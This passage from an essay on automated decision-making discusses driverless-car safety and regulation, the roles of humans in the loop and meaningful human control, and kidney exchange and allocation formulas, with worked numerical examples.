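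Lobel's evidence about cars is weaker. She writes that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error and that automated vehicles could reduce this dramatically. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) explain that the figure counts crashes whose immediate cause was human error, which investigators infer when they find no obvious fault in the vehicle or the road. Suppose a driver brakes too late on a dark, icy bend. The crash may count as human error even if better lighting would have prevented it, and a machine might have braked too late as well. The figure also leaves out any new kinds of crash that machines might cause. It is therefore a poor estimate of how many crashes automated vehicles would prevent.

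She also cites Governor Newsom's veto of California's 2023 truck bill as a response to evidence that self-driving trucks improve safety, though that was not the main reason he gave.

### What waiting costs

Delay leads to more deaths because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, and about 1.19 million die on the world's roads each year, according to Rafe and Das's *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026).

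Some invented round numbers show how the cost adds up. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year when only humans drive, and the total distance people travel stays the same. The lives that driverless cars save each year are then:

40,000 × the cars' share of all miles × their safety advantage per mile

If the cars cover 10 percent of miles and are 10 percent safer, they save 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400 lives a year. A government could allow them at that point or wait 20 years, until they are 90 percent safer.

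| Decade | Allow at once | Lives saved | Wait 20 years | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% of miles, 10% safer | 4,000 | No cars | 0 |
| Second | 50% of miles, 50% safer | 100,000 | No cars | 0 |
| Third | 80% of miles, 90% safer | 288,000 | 50% of miles, 90% safer | 180,000 |
| Total | | 392,000 | | 180,000 |

Waiting leads to 212,000 more deaths in this example, nearly all because of the length of the wait and the later start to adoption. The cars' small initial advantage saves only 4,000 people in ten years. If private testing could make the cars 90 percent safer within ten years, whether or not the public used them, waiting those ten years would lead to 4,000 more deaths, plus those caused by slower adoption.

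The same arithmetic explains why Woods would accept a worse machine. If the cars were 20 percent more dangerous than human drivers during the first decade, they would cause 8,000 extra deaths, but allowing them at once would still save 200,000 more lives overall than waiting. However, those 8,000 people would die for the benefit of others, many without having agreed to the risk, and the improvement meant to make up for their deaths would be only a forecast at the time. Sparrow and Howard's rule against selling such cars avoids that gamble, but the delay may lead to far more deaths.

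A 2017 model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organization, popularized this reasoning. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares letting consumers use automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the model's 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and cover 80 percent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, cover 80 percent of miles after 30 years and save 580,000 lives. Introducing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the near term in most.

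These results rely partly on the idea that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says this did not influence the report.) Neither scenario has happened. Waymo built its record with a fleet it runs itself, so its cars gained experience without waiting for millions of people to buy them.

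Kalra herself did not recommend putting cars on sale the moment they beat the average driver. She warned that one crash might provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere in between. In the invented example, if a notorious crash led the government to ban the cars for the whole second decade, and lingering distrust held them to 25 percent of miles in the third, allowing them at once would save 94,000 lives, about half as many as waiting.

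### Why people ask more of machines

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks a double standard is already costing lives. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, begins with a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Traffic signals went dark across a third of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections because they were asking remote staff for confirmation faster than the staff could respond. Waymo reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections, and none crashed. The stalled cars made the news, but the roughly 115 people who die on American roads on an average day, by Slotkin's count, did not. (The 2025 estimate works out to about 100 a day.)

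His complaint is fair but incomplete, because a crash count doesn't cover the whole problem. Cars that stop in an intersection during an emergency can block an ambulance, and cars running the same software may all stop at once.

Slotkin attributes the double standard to illusory superiority, the tendency of most people to think they are better than average. He argues that we compare the machine with an idealized version of ourselves. Shariff and colleagues had tested this explanation in three studies of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11 percent would accept a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average. The median respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone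 drove the way they did, and the people who rated themselves highest wanted the car to be safest.

People could not rate themselves worse than average on the scale in that study, so in the second study 896 people ranked themselves against other American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them. The respondents also demanded more of a self-driving car than of a human driver.

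If people demand so much because they overrate their own driving, correcting that belief should lower their demands. In the third study, the researchers first told half of the 1,925 participants about the illusion. That half rated themselves at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. Slotkin's explanation therefore seems to be at most part of the answer, and people appear to have a separate reluctance to let a machine drive them.

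Some of that caution may be reasonable. Shariff and colleagues point out that it could take billions of miles of driving to prove a small safety advantage, so an early claim that a car is 10 percent safer might well be wrong. Their studies also asked people what they would accept as passengers, which by Woods's own distinction is largely a private choice. They did not measure how safe people think other people's driverless cars must be to share the road with them.

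People also do not always blame the machine more. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When one was driving correctly and the other took over and caused the crash, participants mostly blamed whichever had made the mistake. When one made an error and the other failed to correct it, they held the human more responsible, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study (786 participants).

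The machine also received less blame when a human was present. In a second study, with 382 participants, the machine's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation in cars with shared control. Woods is concerned about the opposite bias, so "robophobia" looks too simple as a general account of how people judge machines.

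Reminding people how badly humans drive may not change their views much either. Rafe and Das analyzed a national survey by the Pew Research Center and found that people who worried about dangerous driving in their community rated AI's driving slightly higher relative to that of humans. But they also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI in general, which went with a lower rating, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

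### Taking away the steering wheel

Müller and Gogoll argue in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* that if the evidence eventually left no doubt that driverless cars were far safer, there would be a moral case for banning human drivers from regular traffic. They expect car lovers to resist, and propose a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving. Such a ban could still allow driving on a private track, where it endangers few people who haven't agreed to the risk.

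The obvious objection is that people should be free to drive. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that many people enjoy driving and express themselves through it. The legal commentary site Verdict (2016) answers that the case for liberty is strongest when people risk only themselves. An adult can at least argue for a right to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, but no one now claims a right to drive without turn signals. This seems right when human drivers are much more dangerous than machines. When the difference is small, liberty should count for more, because people already routinely impose slight risks on one another just for enjoyment, for example by going for a Sunday drive.

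Cost is a more practical objection. The average car on American roads was more than 11 years old when Sparrow and Howard wrote, so a sudden ban on human driving would have left most households with a car they could not legally use. They concede that governments could not get political support for such a ban. They suggest that governments instead ban the manufacture of cars with manual controls after a certain date, or forbid people to drive manually on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. Either rule would let poorer people keep their old cars, but they might face higher insurance premiums and more lawsuits as human driving came to look negligent. Sparrow and Howard hope that shared fleets and publicly supported minibuses would make travel cheaper, which is more plausible in a city than in a remote village.

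Driverless cars would also help people who cannot drive now. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that older people, people with medical conditions and others who do not drive could add up to 14 percent to the total distance traveled. That extra travel would offset some of the gain in safety. If every car were 10 percent safer per mile and total travel rose by 14 percent, deaths would rise by about 3 percent (0.9 × 1.14 = 1.026). The cars would have to be just over 12 percent safer to keep deaths from rising.

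Who bears the risk also matters. *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five factors that help decide whether a risk is morally acceptable, including informed consent and a just distribution of risks and benefits. For example, a new technology could reduce total deaths but kill more pedestrians, who would then have reason to object.

People who no longer drive will also lose the skill. Sparrow and Howard treat this as a reason not to rely on humans as a backup, because a driver who rarely practices will be of little use in an emergency. Woods makes a similar point about aviation, where automation has made some pilots complacent but has also made flying far safer. On this view, the safety record already includes any harm from lost skill. The exception is a rare failure that stops a whole fleet at once. During the San Francisco power cut, human drivers could steer around the stalled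 cars, but if nobody in the city had been able to drive, people would have had to wait for the system to recover.

The best objection is that a car can be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers, because a small share of drivers causes most fatal crashes. Suppose that of 100 people who drive equally far, ten reckless ones each injure ten people over some period and the other 90 each injure one. Together they injure 190 people, an average of 1.9 each. A driverless car that is 10 percent safer than average would injure 1.71. Replacing all 100 drivers with such cars would reduce the total to 171, while replacing only the ten reckless drivers would reduce it to about 107.

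Sparrow and Howard discuss this problem mainly in terms of the careful driver's own safety. They reply that governments should aim to reduce total deaths, and that delaying the cars until they are safer than the best driver would risk many lives to protect a few. But a government could avoid that delay without replacing every driver. It could let anyone use the cars and ban only people with a record of dangerous driving from driving themselves, though such records are an imperfect guide to who will crash next. The comparison with a drunk robot also does not apply to the careful drivers in this example, since each of them endangers others less than the machine would.

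They also expect engineers to quickly close the gap between the average driver and the best one. A car 90 percent safer than the average driver would injure 0.19 people for each driver it replaced, and even the careful drivers would be about five times as dangerous as the car.

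## The view that people should set the rules and machines should apply them

Guterres wants a human to make every life-or-death decision, and Sparrow and Howard want people to stop driving once machines do it better. On a third view, people would make the decisions that affect every case, by choosing the machine's aims, setting its limits, testing it and withdrawing it if it did badly. The machine would decide the individual cases. Having a person approve each decision would be one safety measure among several, worth using only where it helps.

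California already treats driverless cars roughly this way. Engineers train the car to avoid hitting people, traffic law limits what it may do, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke the company's permit, but no person approves each turn. The view appeals to people who think a committee with months to deliberate will judge better than a tired surgeon at 3 a.m. The drawback is that a bad rule, unlike a surgeon's mistake in a single case, leads to the wrong decision in every case of its kind until someone changes it.

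### What a human in the loop is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take no side on whether machines should make weighty decisions. The three law professors complain that lawmakers who require a human seldom say what she should do. They list nine jobs that she might have:

- correcting the machine's errors and biases, or adjusting its output to unusual circumstances
- taking over or stopping the system when it fails
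- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects
- bearing legal or moral responsibility
- standing as proof that somebody has done something about the risk
- slowing the system down
- keeping a job that automation would otherwise eliminate
- helping people use the system, for example by entering their data

These jobs require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to see how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no powers.

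California's truck bills, which the Teamsters backed for both safety and jobs, show why this matters. If the human operator is there to prevent crashes, the state can test whether she prevents any, and a better machine might be able to replace her. If the aim is to keep her employed, her presence is enough, and the state has to ask how much of an increase in shipping costs, and perhaps in crashes, her job justifies. Crootof and colleagues warn that people often defend jobs with arguments about errors, which makes both questions harder to discuss.

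Their example of error correction comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The program sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers probably helped, although they may have seen different kinds of cases. But 44 percent is still a terrible error rate, and the better remedy was surely to test the program before using it and withdraw it when it failed.

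### Why human and machine strengths do not simply add up

In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what humans do better and what machines do better in air traffic control. Machines were better at routine, repetitive tasks, for example, and humans at improvising. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at." A human and a machine working together would therefore seem to have the strengths of both.

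Crootof and colleagues call this assumption the MABA-MABA trap. Adding a person creates a new system, which can fail in ways that neither part would fail alone. The machine may work too fast for her to use her judgment, or she may be so slow that its speed is wasted. Her skills may also fade. (How well human reviewers perform in experiments is a separate matter.)

A collision at sea shows how more human control can make a system less safe. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John McCain* hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realizing it. A notice on the screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong station.

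The combination can also work very well. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, describes a 2005 online chess tournament that people could enter alone, in teams or with computers. Two American amateurs with computers beat a supercomputer and several teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters but much better at working with their machines.

Jones examined five cases in which the law had responded to automation and concluded that simply adding or removing a human tends to leave what lawmakers wanted to protect more exposed than before. This counts against both a blanket rule requiring a human in the loop and Lobel's proposal to prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

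Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system. American rules for automatic train-stopping equipment come close to what they want. Designers must warn the operator well before she has to act and tell her what the system is doing and why. They must also keep her involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so she doesn't lose track of the situation. Such rules are detailed and expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that keeping a human in the loop isn't always worth the effort. Performance standards, audits or a right to contest the decision may serve the same purpose better.

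### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate over autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control," but for years nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
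- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

The two philosophers took the idea from the debate on free will, where some argue that a person controls an action if it comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons, even if she could not have done anything else. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision.

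Suppose the people who design a driverless car want it to protect children. The car tracks that reason if it drives more cautiously around children and near schools. In Santa Monica the Waymo car braked for the girl, but investigators want to know whether it was already driving more cautiously because of the school. Tracing would require a person who was in a position to control the car's behavior near schools and can answer for it, perhaps the manager who approved that behavior.

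The Austin school bus case shows that having a human in the loop does not guarantee tracking, since the remote worker's wrong answer let the car drive past the bus. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that a person and a computer take turns driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. The driver may be able to take the wheel at any moment, but if the car keeps its speed in fog that would make her slow down, it isn't responding to her reasons.

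The tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven refer to the people who design and deploy the system, which leaves out pedestrians. The word "moral" presumably rules out a company's wish to save money. But a company could sincerely believe that its passengers' safety comes first and build a car that tracks this belief perfectly, even though pedestrians might object.

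### Trading kidneys

Suppose three patients, each with a willing donor who is not a match, join a kidney exchange to trade donors:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Why the donor cannot give to this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | A | Blood type |
| 2 | A | B | Blood type |
| 3 | B | O | The patient has antibodies against this donor |

A patient can take a kidney from a donor of the same blood type, and anyone can take one from a type O donor, unless antibodies prevent it. Pairs 2 and 3 could therefore swap, which would help two patients but leave patient 1 without a kidney. If donor 1 instead gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1, all three patients get one. Someone working by hand might find the swap first and stop there.

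All the operations in a cycle like this must happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out once her own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Even so, a pool of 200 pairs contains 19,900 possible two-way swaps and about 2.6 million possible three-way cycles. Blood types and antibodies rule out many of these, but choosing one of the remaining trades can rule out others, because a pair can take part in only one. A good trade may use up a donor who would have made two other trades possible. There may also be chains, which begin with someone who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

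Once cycles of three are allowed, finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly as the pool grows. Software still solves the problem for real exchanges by treating each possible cycle or chain as a yes-or-no choice and looking for the set with the highest total value in which no pair appears twice.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) compares a kidney exchange with a driverless car, which must decide by itself because there is no time to ask anyone. In a kidney exchange there is time, but no person can search through all the combinations. A doctor can check that each transplant the computer proposes makes medical sense, but she can't tell by looking whether another combination would have saved more people. People therefore have to make most of their contribution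 earlier, when they decide what the computer should count as best.

### Whose values the rule should carry

The obvious aim is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but this often leaves ties. Suppose one pair has a type A patient and a type B donor, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others. Either way, two patients get a kidney and one doesn't. Unless someone has written a rule for breaking the tie, the choice depends on details of the software.

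Real exchanges use points, which committees often set in ways that outsiders can't easily follow. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare the points that two American programs gave before 2016 in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. One program gave a patient two points for being 17 and three for being at the same hospital center as the donor. The other gave 100 and 25 points for the same criteria. It also gave 125 points to a patient whose antibodies ruled out 80 percent of donors, with no extra points at 98 percent and none at all at 75 percent. The computers applied these rules as written, but the committees had made very different judgments about who should come first.

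Bonnefon and colleagues object to leaving such judgments to experts in ethics because people who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to take part. They can decline to register as organ donors, or to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of strangers. If they did, even a morally perfect rule would save nobody. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to know what people will accept, if only to persuade them to change their minds, though this doesn't show that the public is right.

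Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 members of the public, recruited online, to name characteristics that should and should not affect who gets a kidney. People most often said that age, health-related behavior and general health should count, though the researchers had mentioned age as an example. The researchers then used these three characteristics to describe eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

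The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 94 percent of the comparisons. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer won 6 percent. The researchers turned the choices into scores with a standard statistical model, in which the probability that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is:

score of *i* ÷ (score of *i* + score of *j*)

If the favorite has a score of 1, the next patient has 0.24 and the last has 0.003. The second patient was also 30 and rarely drank, but had previously had cancer. The scores imply that people would choose the favorite over him about 81 percent of the time (1 ÷ 1.24). They do not mean that the favorite's life is worth four times as much, so the researchers used them only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination with the highest total score among those that achieve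 that number.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary program and the new one both found a match for about 62 percent of pairs. But the new program matched the most favored patients nearly twice as often as the least favored, while the ordinary program matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs who were hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Although the new program's rule only breaks ties, it could decide whether a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood gets a kidney.

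The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, so a committee could agree on a ranking without settling exactly how much each characteristic should count. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their own ranking, because it came from online volunteers and covered only a few simple characteristics. They would want patients, donors and hospital staff to help create a real one.

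### Whether a model can capture moral judgment

Several of the same researchers later questioned whether such models reflect how people think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices between pairs of patients.

Many models of moral judgment give each characteristic a fixed weight and add up the results, so a second child adds as much to a patient's score as the first. Some participants added up points in roughly this way, but half of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise departed from a simple scale. One thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but did not want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. Others counted dependents only if they were young, so the weight of one characteristic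 depended on another. A list of if-then rules can represent thresholds, but it might need an impractical number of rules, and different ones for each person.

Freedman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scoring each of their eight patients separately, so their simulations did not assume that characteristics add up. That was possible only because there were so few patients. Six characteristics with five levels each would produce 15,625 kinds of patient, far too many to compare directly.

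Even a better model could not capture a settled opinion where people had none. Four participants changed their minds during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A seven-minute online survey, the average length in the earlier study, may record opinions that people would abandon if asked to explain them. Twenty interviews can't show how common such changes and doubts are among the public. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

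Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to correct for such weaknesses by predicting what people would say if they were informed, unbiased and not confused. Their program would advise a surgeon and leave the decision to him. If it predicted that he would choose differently when rested and fully informed, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague. This seems a sensible use of an imperfect model, but someone has to decide which of the surgeon's reasons are errors and which are values, and people will disagree about that too.

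The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and others in which people decided whether a driverless car should harm its passengers or pedestrians. The researchers varied who the passengers and pedestrians were, and respondents generally preferred to spare the young, much as Freedman's respondents did. Keswani and colleagues note that other researchers have since used the answers to train models that predict moral judgments.

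Cars rarely face such a stark choice. Bonnefon and colleagues defend these dilemmas as a simple way to show the public a real trade-off, since every complex maneuver shifts a little risk between passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answers are hard to use. An engineer who knows that most people would save a child before an old man still doesn't know how much room a car should leave when passing a cyclist.

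### Where written rules run out

Supporters of this view also have to answer Asaro's point that people cannot foresee every case when they write rules. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, and a doctor who knows her patient can correct it. Supporters of rules can reply that the machine should pass uncertain cases to a person, but it can pass on only the cases it identifies as uncertain, and it would not identify this one if nobody had recorded the patient's religion. This is a good reason to keep a doctor involved in treatment, but a weaker reason to let her adjust the order of a waiting list, where every exception she makes moves another patient down.

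The people who write a rule may also be unrepresentative, or serve their own interests. A large hospital could benefit from a rule that favors patients at the same center as the donor, for example, and a committee of transplant doctors might not see anything wrong with it. Asking the public reduces this danger but brings others. Most people don't have five drinks a day, so they lose nothing by putting heavy drinkers last, and the Seattle committee that judged dialysis patients by their churchgoing consisted mostly of laypeople. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave out characteristics that nearly everyone rejects, such as race, but they acknowledge that others, such as a postal code, can stand in for them. The best protection is probably to publish the rule and its results. People who lose by it can then object, as they have with the US kidney formula, whereas a surgeon's private preferences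 are much harder to challenge.

Trained systems pose a more basic problem because they may follow no rule that people wrote. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a program that learns to predict moral judgments without human categories may do so well but give no reasons that people would recognize. If control means writing the rule, people have much less control over a trained car like Waymo's than over the kidney list.

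Tracking offers a partial answer, since people can test whether a system responds to the right things even if they cannot read its reasoning. They can simulate a child running into the road a thousand times and refuse to license a car that reacts too late. They can also set limits on results. Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose crashes kill seven. Even if no engineer chose either ratio, a regulator could forbid the second, just as many regulators banned rigid front bars that protected a car's occupants at other people's expense. However, fatal crashes are rare, so it could take years of driving to measure such a ratio reliably, and people the limit was meant to protect would die in the meantime.

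## How a formula decides who gets an organ

The natural comparison for an organ formula is a group of people choosing the patients themselves, as a Seattle committee did for dialysis in the early 1960s. Shana Alexander transcribed some of the committee's discussion for *Life*, and Quartz's *How AI changed organ donation in the US* (2018) reproduces a passage.

### A committee without rules

The Seattle center opened in January 1962 and had room for ten patients. Doctors ruled out everyone over 45 and all children. Seven anonymous citizens (a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon) then chose among the rest. They accepted only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. Otherwise they could use any criteria they liked. They considered income, family, churchgoing, education, savings, emotional stability and past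 deeds.

In the passage from *Life*, the group considered five candidates. The surgeon took a small businessman's active role in his church as a sign of moral strength. The minister pointed out that the man might simply belong to a more active church. The banker suggested ruling out a chemist and an accountant because both had savings, and the lawyer added that their families would not become a burden on society. The state official objected that this would penalize the people who had planned ahead the most. The labor leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six.

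Within about a minute, the same savings had become both a reason to let a man die and evidence of his good character. A formula could include savings too, but whoever wrote it would have to decide whether they counted for or against a patient and apply the same rule to everyone.

David Robinson, a technology and policy scholar, tells the committee's story in his book *Voices in the Code*. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he explains that Belding Scribner, the doctor whose Teflon tube made long-term dialysis possible, set up the committee because he thought doctors were experts on medicine but not the only experts on ethics. When the public learned of the committee, people objected that it had no clear rules and seemed to favor men who supported families. One critic wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau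 with bad kidneys." The committee shut down, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. That ended this kind of rationing but could not produce more kidneys to transplant.

The episode discredited unwritten standards more than it discredited letting people choose. A committee that published its criteria and applied them the same way to every patient would have avoided most of the criticism, and its method would have been close to a formula.

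### From a donor to a ranked list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules that the national computer system applies. The current points for kidneys come from policies that took effect on October 31, 2024 (OPTN, 2024), and OPTN's *Policies*, a running list of amendments, shows no change to those points up to November 2025.

The computer first removes candidates who could not take the kidney because of their blood type or antibodies. It also removes some who could. Almost anyone can take a type O kidney, but OPTN reserves nearly all of them for type O patients, who can usually take no other kind and would otherwise wait much longer. "Sensitized" patients have antibodies, often from a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant, that would attack many donors' kidneys. The system records the percentage of donors that each patient's antibodies rule out.

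The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) rates the kidney itself, starting with a sum of numbers based on facts about the donor. Each year of age over 40 adds 0.0092, and each year over 50 adds another 0.0067. High blood pressure adds 0.1106, diabetes 0.2577 and death from a stroke 0.0743. The sum also includes terms for height, weight, how the donor died and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys work badly).

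Take two donors who are both 170 cm tall, weigh 80 kg and have a creatinine of 1, which makes those other terms zero. One is 45 and died in a car crash. The other is 60, had high blood pressure and died of a stroke:

- Donor aged 45: 5 × 0.0092 = 0.046
- Donor aged 60: 20 × 0.0092 + 10 × 0.0067 + 0.1106 + 0.0743 = 0.436

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers gives risk indexes of 1.05 and 1.55, so the older donor's index is nearly 50 percent higher. A donor's KDPI is the percentage of recent donors whose index was no higher than that donor's. A kidney with a KDPI of 20 percent should therefore outlast those from about 80 percent of recent donors.

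Adult candidates get a similar score for how long they are likely to live after a transplant. For someone over 25 who is on dialysis and does not have diabetes, it starts from:

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if she has had a transplant before

Diabetes adds 1.262 to the total and changes the other weights. A higher total means a shorter expected life, and the computer again converts it into a percentage. Candidates at 20 percent or below are the fifth with the longest expected lives.

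The computer then sorts candidates into priority classes. There are four different sets of classes, depending on the KDPI, with 43 classes for the best kidneys and 25 for the worst. For the best kidneys, those with a KDPI of 20 percent or less, the order is roughly:

1. candidates whose antibodies rule out practically every donor
2. people who once donated an organ themselves
3. people who joined the list before they turned 18
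4. people who have run out of the usual ways to connect to a dialysis machine
5. candidates whose antibodies rule out 98 or 99 percent of donors
6. very close tissue matches, with some exceptions
7. the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival
8. everyone else within 250 nautical miles
9. most candidates farther away

Points rank candidates only within a class. Candidates get one point for each year of waiting. For adults, waiting time starts when they begin dialysis or, once they have registered, when their kidney function falls to a set level. Candidates also get up to two points for being close to the donor's hospital, up to two for a partial tissue match, and more points the harder it is to find them a donor. Those whose antibodies rule out 50 percent of donors get 0.48 points, rising to 6.71 points at 90 percent and 202.1 points at 100 percent.

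Doctors still have some discretion over what goes into the formula. For example, the fourth group is for patients whom a kidney specialist and a surgeon have certified as medically urgent, and a committee later reviews the doctors' use of that status.

### Three candidates and three kidneys

Ana, Ben and Ruth are invented candidates. All three have the donor's blood type, none is a close tissue match, and each began waiting on the day they started dialysis. Ben has diabetes, and Ruth has had a transplant before. The points for each item are in brackets.

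| Candidate | Years waiting | Donors ruled out by antibodies | Nautical miles from donor | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 34 | 3 (3.00) | 0% (0) | 25 (1.80) | 4.80 |
| Ben, 58 | 5 (5.00) | 0% (0) | 200 (0.40) | 5.40 |
| Ruth, 49 | 2 (2.00) | 80% (2.46) | 100 (1.20) | 5.66 |

If the kidney has a KDPI of 50 percent, all three are in the same class, so their points determine the order. Ruth comes first, then Ben, then Ana.

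If the KDPI is 15 percent, expected survival also counts. The survival formula gives Ana 0.86, Ruth 1.87 and Ben 2.71. If only Ana is in the best fifth, she is in a higher class than the others and comes first despite having the fewest points. Ruth comes second and Ben third.

A kidney with a KDPI of 90 percent goes only to patients who have agreed to accept such a kidney. If all three have agreed, Ben comes first, because OPTN gives no points for antibodies when it allocates these kidneys. Ana is second, and Ruth drops to last with 3.20 points.

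So each of them is first in line for one of the kidneys, and there is no single list with one person at the top. Ben's first place for the poor kidney is open to question. He has waited longest, so he will rank high for many kidneys and may prefer to wait for a better one, and his years on dialysis may make a poor one riskier for him. According to OPTN (2025), the kidney committee has briefly considered offering such kidneys first to people who have waited less.

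The example also shows how arbitrary the boundaries can be. If Ruth's antibodies ruled out 79 percent of donors instead of 80, she would get 1.58 points for them and a total of 4.78. That one percentage point would move her from first place to last for the middling kidney. A doctor comparing the three patients would surely not give it so much weight. But the doctor might overlook Ruth's special difficulty finding a donor, which the formula always counts.

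### Ten years of argument

The rule that favors Ana for the best kidneys is a compromise. Robinson writes that, from about 2004, the people redesigning the kidney formula wanted to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. The idea was popular with doctors who thought a year of life was worth the same no matter whose it was.

Suppose a kidney would give a 30-year-old 15 extra years and a 65-year-old five. The proposed rule would give it to the 30-year-old. As long as suitable young candidates kept joining the list, they would keep getting the kidneys, and many older people would never get one. People at public meetings said this was unfair. Robinson also objects that the rule would have penalized patients for having received poor medical care. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of worse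 access to medical care, and patients whose health had suffered from poor care could expect to gain fewer years from a transplant.

The new rules matched the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of candidates expected to live longest, and left everyone some chance of a transplant. OPTN (2013) announced them in July 2013, and they were phased in, taking full effect at the end of 2014. The kidney committee later considered matching all kidneys and patients by expected survival, but kept the limit of 20 percent, partly because it doubted that the scores for kidneys and patients were accurate enough in the middle of the range.

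Robinson admires the process more than the result. He praises four practices: letting the public take part, explaining the system in plain language, forecasting the effects of a change before making it, and having a separate organization audit the results. The forecasts seem especially valuable because they let people see whom a neutral-sounding aim would exclude. The Seattle committee never had to predict how its preferences would affect later patients.

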